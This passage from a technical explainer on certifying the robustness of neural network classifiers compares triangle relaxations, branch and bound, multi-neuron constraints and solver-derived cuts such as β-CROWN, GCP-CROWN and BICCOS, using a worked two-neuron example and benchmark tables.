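The experiments compared three ways of computing the bound. The fastest used Wong and Kolter's backward pass throughout. The second used the backward pass for l and u and a linear program for the output. The slowest solved linear programs for every neuron's l and u and for the output, and so gave the best bound that any method of this kind can reach. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

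The networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Some were convolutional, and others had one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100. The team trained them normally, on images altered by an attack, or with Wong and Kolter's bound in the training objective.

One measure was the robust error, the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies for at least one allowed change. An attack gives a lower limit on this percentage, and certificates give an upper limit. The team also ran Tjeng and Tedrake's exact verifier for up to an hour per problem. Where it ran out of time, the table shows the range in which the true value must lie. These results are for the digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, where ε is the largest change allowed to each pixel:

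| Training | ε | Attack | Exact verifier | Linear programs throughout | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With the bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

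In the third row, the linear programs reduce the certified error from 13.40 to 10.04 per cent. The true value is at most 5.78 per cent, so they close less than half of the gap. In the fourth row, the exact verifier proves about 66 per cent of the images robust, while the best triangle bound proves only 38 per cent. That entire difference comes from the relaxation, since the images that the exact verifier certifies are robust.

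The other measure was the largest ε for which no allowed change alters the classification. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacks, the smallest successful change the attack found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified ε. The ratio was below 1.5 for digit classifiers trained with the bound, and between 1.5 and 2 for every network on the photographs. These ratios are medians over only ten images per dataset. They can also overstate how far the certified ε falls below the true one, because an attack can miss smaller changes that would succeed.

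Salman and colleagues concluded that faster or more accurate methods of the same kind would not close the gap. Later work supports this: even bound propagation with optimised slopes can't give a tighter bound than the best triangle bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) did give tighter bounds, using a tighter relaxation that still treats neurons one at a time, and the leading verifiers now also use case splits and cuts. The 2019 figures therefore describe the triangle relaxation alone, not the current state of verification.

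### How training changes the gap

The last two rows of the table compare two networks with the same architecture and the same ε. With the best triangle bound, the verifier proves 38 per cent of images robust for the network trained on attacks and 83 per cent for the one trained with the bound. The second network is only slightly less accurate on unaltered images, with an error of 4.09 per cent compared with 3.33 per cent for the first.

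This kind of training seems to work because it shrinks the terms subtracted in the backward pass. Wong and Kolter's bound subtracts |c|·E for every unstable neuron with a negative coefficient c, so training that raises the bound favours weights that make E or |c| small. The neurons then tend to be stable, nearly stable or unimportant to the output. This also helps exact verifiers, because it leaves fewer cases to check. In the experiment by Salman and colleagues, the exact verifier finished within its time limit on the networks trained with the bound, but ran out of time on some problems for the other networks.

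Training with a larger ε can bring the best triangle bound closer still to the true robust error, but it makes the network less accurate. These are the results for the same architecture when the team trained and tested it with larger changes:

| ε | Error on unaltered images | True robust error | Linear programs throughout | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
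| 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

At ε = 0.3 the best triangle bound is within a third of a percentage point of the true value. But the network misclassifies 39 per cent of ordinary digits, so a tight bound on it has little practical value. The bound from the backward pass is still 7 points too high, even though training used that bound.

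A bound that is loose on ordinary networks can still be useful in training, because the weights adapt to whichever bound the training uses. Salman and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic, which is usually much looser than the triangle, had already produced networks with state-of-the-art certified accuracy with carefully tuned training. They still expected tighter bounds to give better results.

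Even so, training of this kind doesn't make every property easy to settle, as Kaulen's test of α,β-CROWN on such networks showed.

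## What raises the bound beyond what the triangle allows?

Retraining can shrink the relaxation gap, but a verifier usually has to take the network as it is. In the running example, the triangle bound of 0.1 proves f ≥ 0 but not f ≥ 0.5, even though the true minimum is 0.6. To prove the stronger property, a verifier has to use information that the separate triangles leave out. It can split the problem by the state of a neuron, bound a neuron through its individual inputs, or constrain several neurons jointly. Each method takes more computation, and on some networks the bound improves only slightly.

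### Splitting on a neuron's state

Branch and bound chooses an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on (a ≥ 0 and h = a) and one with it off (a ≤ 0 and h = 0). Neither subproblem needs a triangle for that neuron. Every allowed input belongs to at least one of them, so the smaller of their two lower bounds is a lower bound on f*. The verifier discards a subproblem once its bound proves the property there, and splits the others again.

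Suppose the verifier splits on neuron 1 of the running example. If neuron 1 is off, then x1 + x2 ≤ −1, which keeps a2 between 0 and 2. Neuron 2 is then always on, and f = 4.6 − a2 is at least 2.6. If neuron 1 is on, a2 can still take any value from −1 to 3, so neuron 2 keeps its triangle and

f ≥ 4.6 − a1 − 0.75(a2 + 1) = 2.1 − 1.75x1 − 0.25x2 ≥ 0.1.

The overall bound is still 0.1. Before the split, the relaxation reached 0.1 everywhere on the edge x1 = 1, including the corner (1, 1), where a1 = 3. Neuron 1's triangle is exact there, so the whole error of 0.5 comes from neuron 2. Splitting on neuron 2 as well removes this error. The bound is then 2.6 with only neuron 1 on and 0.6 with both on, so the overall bound is 0.6, the exact minimum. Once a verifier has split on every unstable neuron, each remaining case is an exact linear program, so branch and bound is complete if it has enough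 time.

Zhou and colleagues prove that fixing the indicator z at 0 or 1 has the same effect as setting u or l, respectively, to 0 in the triangle, so a verifier can branch without storing any indicators. When z = 0, the constraint h ≤ u·z becomes h ≤ 0, as does the triangle's upper constraint on h when u = 0. When z = 1, the constraint h ≤ a − l(1 − z) becomes h ≤ a, as does the triangle's upper constraint when l = 0.

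Bound propagation can handle splits too. In the case where neuron 1 is off, the backward pass with the old l and u gives f ≥ 3.1 − 0.75x1 + 0.75x2, which has a minimum of 1.6 over the box. This bound doesn't use the condition a1 ≤ 0. Adding β·a1 to the right-hand side, with β ≥ 0, keeps the inequality valid because β·a1 ≤ 0 in this case. At β = 0.75 the x1 term cancels and the bound rises to 2.35. β-CROWN treats every split this way and optimizes the β values and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Recomputing l and u for this case would raise the bound further, to 2.6.

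A verifier can also split the input box. In the running example, one split at x1 = 0 is enough, because both neurons are always on when x1 ≥ 0. The bound is 0.6 on that half and about 1.93 on the other. Splitting at x2 = 0 helps less, giving about 0.27 on each half. When the input has hundreds of pixels, halving the range of one input at a time usually changes the bound too little. The aircraft networks have few inputs, and Zhang and colleagues leave them out of their tests because they require input splits. But neuron splits had an early success on those networks, in the verifier with which Bunel and colleagues outperformed Planet.

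Later progress came mostly from bounding each case faster. The table shows results that Zhang and colleagues collected on oval20, a set of 100 robustness properties for each of three image classifiers. Each property had a time limit of one hour, and a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds in the averages.

| Method | Base network: time | Branches | Timeouts | Deep network: time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
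| BaBSR (LP solver) | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| LP solver, learned choice of neuron | 1,795 s | 565 | 33% | 1,055 s | 132 | 4% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On the base network, β-CROWN examined about 200 times as many branches as BaBSR in a twentieth of the time. Some of the figures come from earlier papers and different hardware, but that can't explain a difference this large. Choosing better neurons to split also helps. Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to choose them, which reduced timeouts on the deep network from 39 to 4 per cent.

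Branching requires too many cases when many neurons contribute to the gap independently. If we add the outputs of n copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, the true minimum is 0.6n and the triangle bound is 0.1n. To prove that the total is at least 0.5n, the verifier has to split most of the copies, and the cases multiply. If it finishes one copy before starting the next, it needs 41 final cases for ten copies and more than ten trillion for 100. Each copy is no harder to bound than the original example, so a relaxation that is tight on one copy would prove the property without any splits.

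### Bounding a neuron through its separate inputs

The triangle gives the same bounds on a neuron's output for all inputs with the same pre-activation. For neuron 1, a1 = 1 at both (0, 0) and (1, −1), and the triangle allows h1 to reach 1.5 at each, although the ReLU gives 1. Any convex relaxation must allow 1.5 at (0, 0), because that point is midway between (1, 1), where h1 = 3, and (−1, −1), where h1 = 0. But (1, −1) is a corner of the box, so it doesn't lie between two other allowed inputs, and a convex relaxation that keeps x1 and x2 as separate variables can be exact there.

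In this example, two upper limits replace the triangle's single one:

h1 ≤ 0.5x1 + x2 + 1.5,  h1 ≤ x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.5.

Their average is 0.75(x1 + x2 + 2), the triangle's upper limit, so together they are at least as tight. Both are valid because h1 is convex and they hold at all four corners. The corresponding limit for neuron 2 is h2 ≤ 0.5x1 − x2 + 1.5. Adding it to the first limit on h1 gives

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 3 ≤ 4,

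and so f ≥ 0.6, the exact minimum, without a split. For n separate copies, two such inequalities per copy prove the exact minimum of 0.6n.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, derive these limits for any number of inputs. The idea is easiest to see by reading the relaxation as an average of an "on" case with weight z and an "off" case with weight 1 − z. In neuron 1, only the "on" case contributes to h1. The bias contributes 1·z. Input x1 contributes its value in the "on" case times z, which is at most z because x1 ≤ 1. It is also at most x1 + 1 − z, because the "off" case must account for at least −(1 − z) of the average. The same two limits apply to x2. Choosing one limit for each input gives four inequalities:

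| Limit used for x1 | Limit used for x2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z | z | h1 ≤ 3z |
| x1 + 1 − z | x2 + 1 − z | h1 ≤ a1 + 1 − z |
| x1 + 1 − z | z | h1 ≤ x1 + 1 + z |
| z | x2 + 1 − z | h1 ≤ x2 + 1 + z |

The top two rows are the upper limits of the ordinary MIP encoding, and the others are new. Adding the last row to the second cancels z and gives 2h1 ≤ x1 + 2x2 + 3, the inequality used in the proof.

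A neuron with d inputs has 2^d such choices, and the Anderson paper shows that none of the resulting inequalities is redundant. According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, the number of inequalities left after eliminating z can still be as high as ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ of the d inputs. This maximum is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 1.8 million for twenty.

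The verifier can look for a violated inequality without listing all 2^d. It first solves the relaxation with the constraints it already has. For each input, it then takes the smaller of the two limits at that solution. The sum of these smaller limits gives the tightest inequality at that solution, so d comparisons are enough to check whether the solution violates any of them.

Suppose the solver returns the input (1, −1) with h1 = 1.5 and z = 0.5. The limits are 0.5 and 1.5 for x1, and 0.5 and −0.5 for x2. Taking the smaller limit for each input gives the constraint h1 ≤ x2 + 1 + z, which limits h1 to 0.5 at this solution. The verifier adds this constraint and solves again. Now z can rise to 1, but h1 can't exceed its true value of 1 at this input. The next solution is at (1, 1), where neuron 2's value is too high, and adding the matching constraint for neuron 2 brings the bound to 0.6.

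The gain over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron computes the ReLU of the sum of n inputs, where n is even and each input ranges over [−1, 1]. At the corner where the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the sum and the true post-activation are both 0, but the triangle allows a post-activation of up to n/2.

Anderson and colleagues tested the method on 100 robustness problems for a small digit classifier, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The times and gaps are geometric averages, adjusted so that very small values have less influence:

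| Method | Time | Remaining gap | Problems on which it was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoding, multi-input inequalities added as needed | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 |
| Ordinary encoding, Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 |
| Extended encoding | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 |
| Ordinary encoding, no cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 |

The extended encoding is as tight as all the multi-input inequalities together, but it needs a separate copy of the previous layer's values for every neuron. A network with 784 inputs and two layers of 1,000 neurons would need about 1.8 million continuous variables instead of 2,784. On a larger classifier, the team compared only the bounds. After a few rounds of adding inequalities, their bound nearly matched Gurobi's in a small fraction of the time.

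*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* also builds the inequalities into bound propagation. Its algorithm, FastC2V, runs a backward pass, finds the input at which the bound is lowest, and runs a forward pass to estimate the neurons' values at that input. It then replaces the upper line of any neuron that violates a multi-input inequality and repeats the backward pass. In the paper's experiments, this fast method verified more than an LP solver that used the triangle at every neuron.

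Finding and using the inequalities takes extra time, though, which can outweigh the gain when they are combined with branch and bound. On oval20's base network, one verifier that combined the two needed an average of 12,005 branches, compared with β-CROWN's 208,018. β-CROWN was still faster, taking 118 seconds instead of 382, and it timed out on 3 per cent of the properties instead of 7.

In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs are post-activations, and the method assumes that they vary independently within their ranges. For the second-layer neuron max(h1 + h2 − 3, 0), with h1 and h2 each between 0 and 3, the multi-input limits are h1 and h2. At h1 = h2 = 2, they allow an output of 2, while a triangle with exact pre-activation bounds allows only the true value, 1. At h1 = 0 and h2 = 3, the multi-input limit is tighter, so a verifier should keep both.

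If a neuron has only one input, the method gives the triangle again, so it can't improve the bound on h1 − h2 for the two identical neurons h1 = h2 = max(x, 0). Closing the gap between that bound and the true value of 0 requires a constraint that contains both neurons.

### Constraining groups of neurons

In the running example, the two triangles together imply

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.75(a1 + a2) + 1.5.

The constant is too large. The smallest valid constant is the maximum of h1 + h2 − 0.75(a1 + a2) over the real network, which we find one on/off pattern at a time. The maximum is 0 with both neurons off and 1 in each of the other three patterns, so the constant can be 1. Since a1 + a2 is at most 4, this gives h1 + h2 ≤ 4 and f ≥ 0.6.

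The k-ReLU method (Singh et al., 2019) uses constraints of this kind for groups of k neurons, and PRIMA is a later version. The method is computationally demanding mainly because there are so many groups. A layer of 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 groups of three, and each group has up to eight on/off patterns. The constraints have also usually required an LP solver.

Zhang and colleagues compare PRIMA with β-CROWN on a classifier of small colour photographs, using 200 test images. PRIMA proved 37.5 per cent of the images robust and β-CROWN 41.5 per cent. MN-BaB, which adds branching to the multi-neuron constraints, proved only 35 per cent with a limit of 600 seconds per image. It took 140 seconds on average, against 50 for β-CROWN, so on networks like this one it was more useful to compute many loose bounds than fewer tight ones.

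*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reduces the computation by constraining only two or three neurons at a time. It chooses them with a score designed for branching, since a neuron worth splitting probably has a loose relaxation. The constraints have the same form as the one above. For each constraint, the method estimates the constant from the ordinary relaxation, then recomputes it for every on/off pattern of the chosen neurons and keeps the largest result. Two neurons give four sign combinations for the coefficients, three give 20 and four would give 72, so the method uses at most three.

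They added the method to Marabou, a verifier based on case splits, and used it only to compute bounds before the first split. The baseline uses DeepPoly for this step. The table shows how many robustness queries each version settled within 235 minutes. Most of the networks use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

| Activations in the digit classifier | Queries | DeepPoly | Two or three chosen neurons | Nearly all neurons |
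|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The selective version settled 99 more queries than the baseline, but 65 came from a single network. It settled no more queries than the baseline on the network with ReLU, sign and maximum units, and many easy queries took longer because it added constraints they didn't need. The version that constrained nearly all neurons usually ran out of time, though it settled every query on the network with products and softmax. None of the networks uses only ReLUs, and Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work.

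### Cuts from a mixed-integer solver

Commercial MIP solvers generate cuts, which are inequalities that link neurons, including neurons in different layers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a solver often needed little branching on problems where fast verifiers timed out, because its cuts had made the relaxation much tighter. Their method, GCP-CROWN, applies those cuts in bound propagation, without the solver's slow linear programs.

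Each cut gets its own nonnegative multiplier. In the running example, let the cut be h1 + h2 − 0.75(a1 + a2) ≤ 1 and its multiplier t. The left side minus 1 is never positive, so adding t times that difference to f can only lower it:

f ≥ 4.6 − (1 − t)(h1 + h2) − 0.75t(a1 + a2) − t.

For t between 0 and 1, the backward pass then replaces the remaining h1 + h2 with its triangle limit, which gives a bound of 0.1 + 0.5t. This bound rises from 0.1 without the cut to 0.6 at t = 1. The same calculation works when a cut contains indicators or neurons from distant layers. The verifier improves both the multipliers and the slopes by gradient ascent.

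GCP-CROWN runs the MIP solver CPLEX on the CPU, with branching switched off, while a GPU does branch and bound. The solver works on the original problem, so its cuts are valid in every branch. The verifier adds new cuts during the search as CPLEX finds them. Unlike most verifiers, it starts with the branches whose bounds are closest to proving the property, so that the harder branches can use better cuts found later.

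On oval20's base network, GCP-CROWN solved every property in an average of 4.1 seconds, compared with 118 for β-CROWN, and needed about an eightieth as many branches. The cuts helped less on the deep network, where β-CROWN already solved every property with an average of 41 branches. They reduced the time there only from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds. The harder oval21 benchmark has 30 properties, of which at most 27 can be true because an attack found violations of the other three. GCP-CROWN proved 22 or 23 (the paper gives both figures), and the best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11.

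GCP-CROWN's weakness is that it relies on a solver, CPLEX, to find cuts. The mixed-integer program grows with the network, so on a large network CPLEX may not return a single cut before time runs out. When Zhou and colleagues tested GCP-CROWN on classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, it proved no more properties than β-CROWN did without cuts.

### Cuts from branches already proved

Ordinary branch and bound discards a proved branch and learns nothing from it. Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, turns it into a cut for the rest of the search. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that puts neurons A and B on and neuron C off. An input that violates the property must then differ from this pattern in at least one neuron. The number of differences is (1 − zA) + (1 − zB) + zC, so any violation satisfies

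(1 − zA) + (1 − zB) + zC ≥ 1, which simplifies to zA + zB − zC ≤ 1.

In general, the sum of the indicators of the neurons that the branch fixed as on, minus the sum for those it fixed as off, is at most one less than the number fixed as on.

Unlike the two-indicator cut in the earlier example, a BICCOS cut can exclude patterns that the network does produce, as long as the property holds there. For example, proving f ≥ 0.5 with both neurons of the running example on gives z1 + z2 ≤ 1. Since h1 + h2 ≤ 3(z1 + z2), the relaxation's minimum rises to at least 1.6, although the network outputs 0.6 for some input. The calculation still proves f ≥ 0.5, because any violation would have to satisfy the cut. But 1.6 is not a lower bound on f*, so a user can't get the margin from it.

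A cut like this often has no effect in the search that produced it. If the verifier splits on neuron 1 and proves the "off" branch, the cut is z1 ≥ 1, which is already true throughout the other branch. BICCOS avoids this by starting several shallow searches with different splits and sharing their cuts. In the running example, one search splits on neuron 1 and another on neuron 2. Each proves its "off" branch with a bound of 2.6, which gives z1 ≥ 1 and z2 ≥ 1. With both cuts, f = 2.6 − 2x1 ≥ 0.6, so neither search has to split again.

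Removing unnecessary conditions also makes a cut stronger. The branch with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off gives the cut z1 − z2 ≤ 0. Without the condition on neuron 1, the bound is still 2.6, so the verifier can instead use z2 ≥ 1, which applies whether neuron 1 is on or off. BICCOS keeps the neurons whose splits have positive multipliers, removes some of the others, choosing those that raised the bound least, and recomputes the bound to check that the proof still works. It also searches level by level instead of following one branch downwards, because branches near the start have fewer conditions and give more general cuts.

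Zhou and colleagues report these shares of properties proved. The last column gives the share for which an attack found no violation, which is an upper limit on the share that can be proved.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
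| cifar100-2024 | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

On networks small enough for the solver's cuts, BICCOS includes them, and they can contribute more than its own cuts. Of the 30 properties in the oval22 benchmark, BICCOS proved 26 with the solver's cuts and 22 without them, while GCP-CROWN proved 25. On the two largest benchmarks in the table, BICCOS proved about 3 percentage points more than β-CROWN, and on cifar100 it is still more than 20 points below the upper limit. The additional shallow searches reduced the share of cifar100 properties proved from 62.5 to 61.5 per cent, presumably because they took time from the main search.

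### When the allowed inputs form a ball

All the bounds so far assume a box of inputs. Some robustness questions instead limit the Euclidean size of the change to the input, so the allowed inputs form a ball. Methods that keep a separate interval for each neuron lose much more precision on a ball than on a box. In 784 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. If we replace the running example's box with the disc of radius 1, each pre-activation can reach about 2.41, but the two can never both exceed 2. Two separate triangles also include the impossible pair (2.41, 2.41).

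Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the shape that a layer's weights turn the ball into, instead of enclosing it in a box, and look for linear bounds on the ReLUs that need to hold only on that shape. The exact condition for this comes from semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming that can also constrain products of variables, and checking it would require an enormous matrix calculation. The method instead uses a simpler condition on the sizes of the matrix entries, which guarantees the exact condition but gives a somewhat looser bound. The rest is an ordinary backward pass on a GPU, and the method can also bound the cases in branch and bound.

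The next table gives the percentage of 200 test images that each method proved robust on four networks trained without limits on how strongly they react to input changes:

| Network | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | New bound, no splits | New bound with splits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 3% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| Digits, trained on attacks | 0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
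| Photographs, normal training | 5% | 24% | 25% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| Photographs, trained on attacks | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

Here the cuts add only 1 point to β-CROWN, while the better relaxation adds at least 27 even without splits. The relaxation takes 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks, compared with about 2.5 for α-CROWN. Its advantage is smaller on networks whose training did limit their reaction to input changes. An earlier semidefinite method from the same group already worked well there, and the new bound proves 2 to 11.5 points more. Chiu and colleagues also describe a version for boxes, but their experiments cover only balls and don't show whether the box version would improve on cuts and case splits for the problems in the earlier tables.
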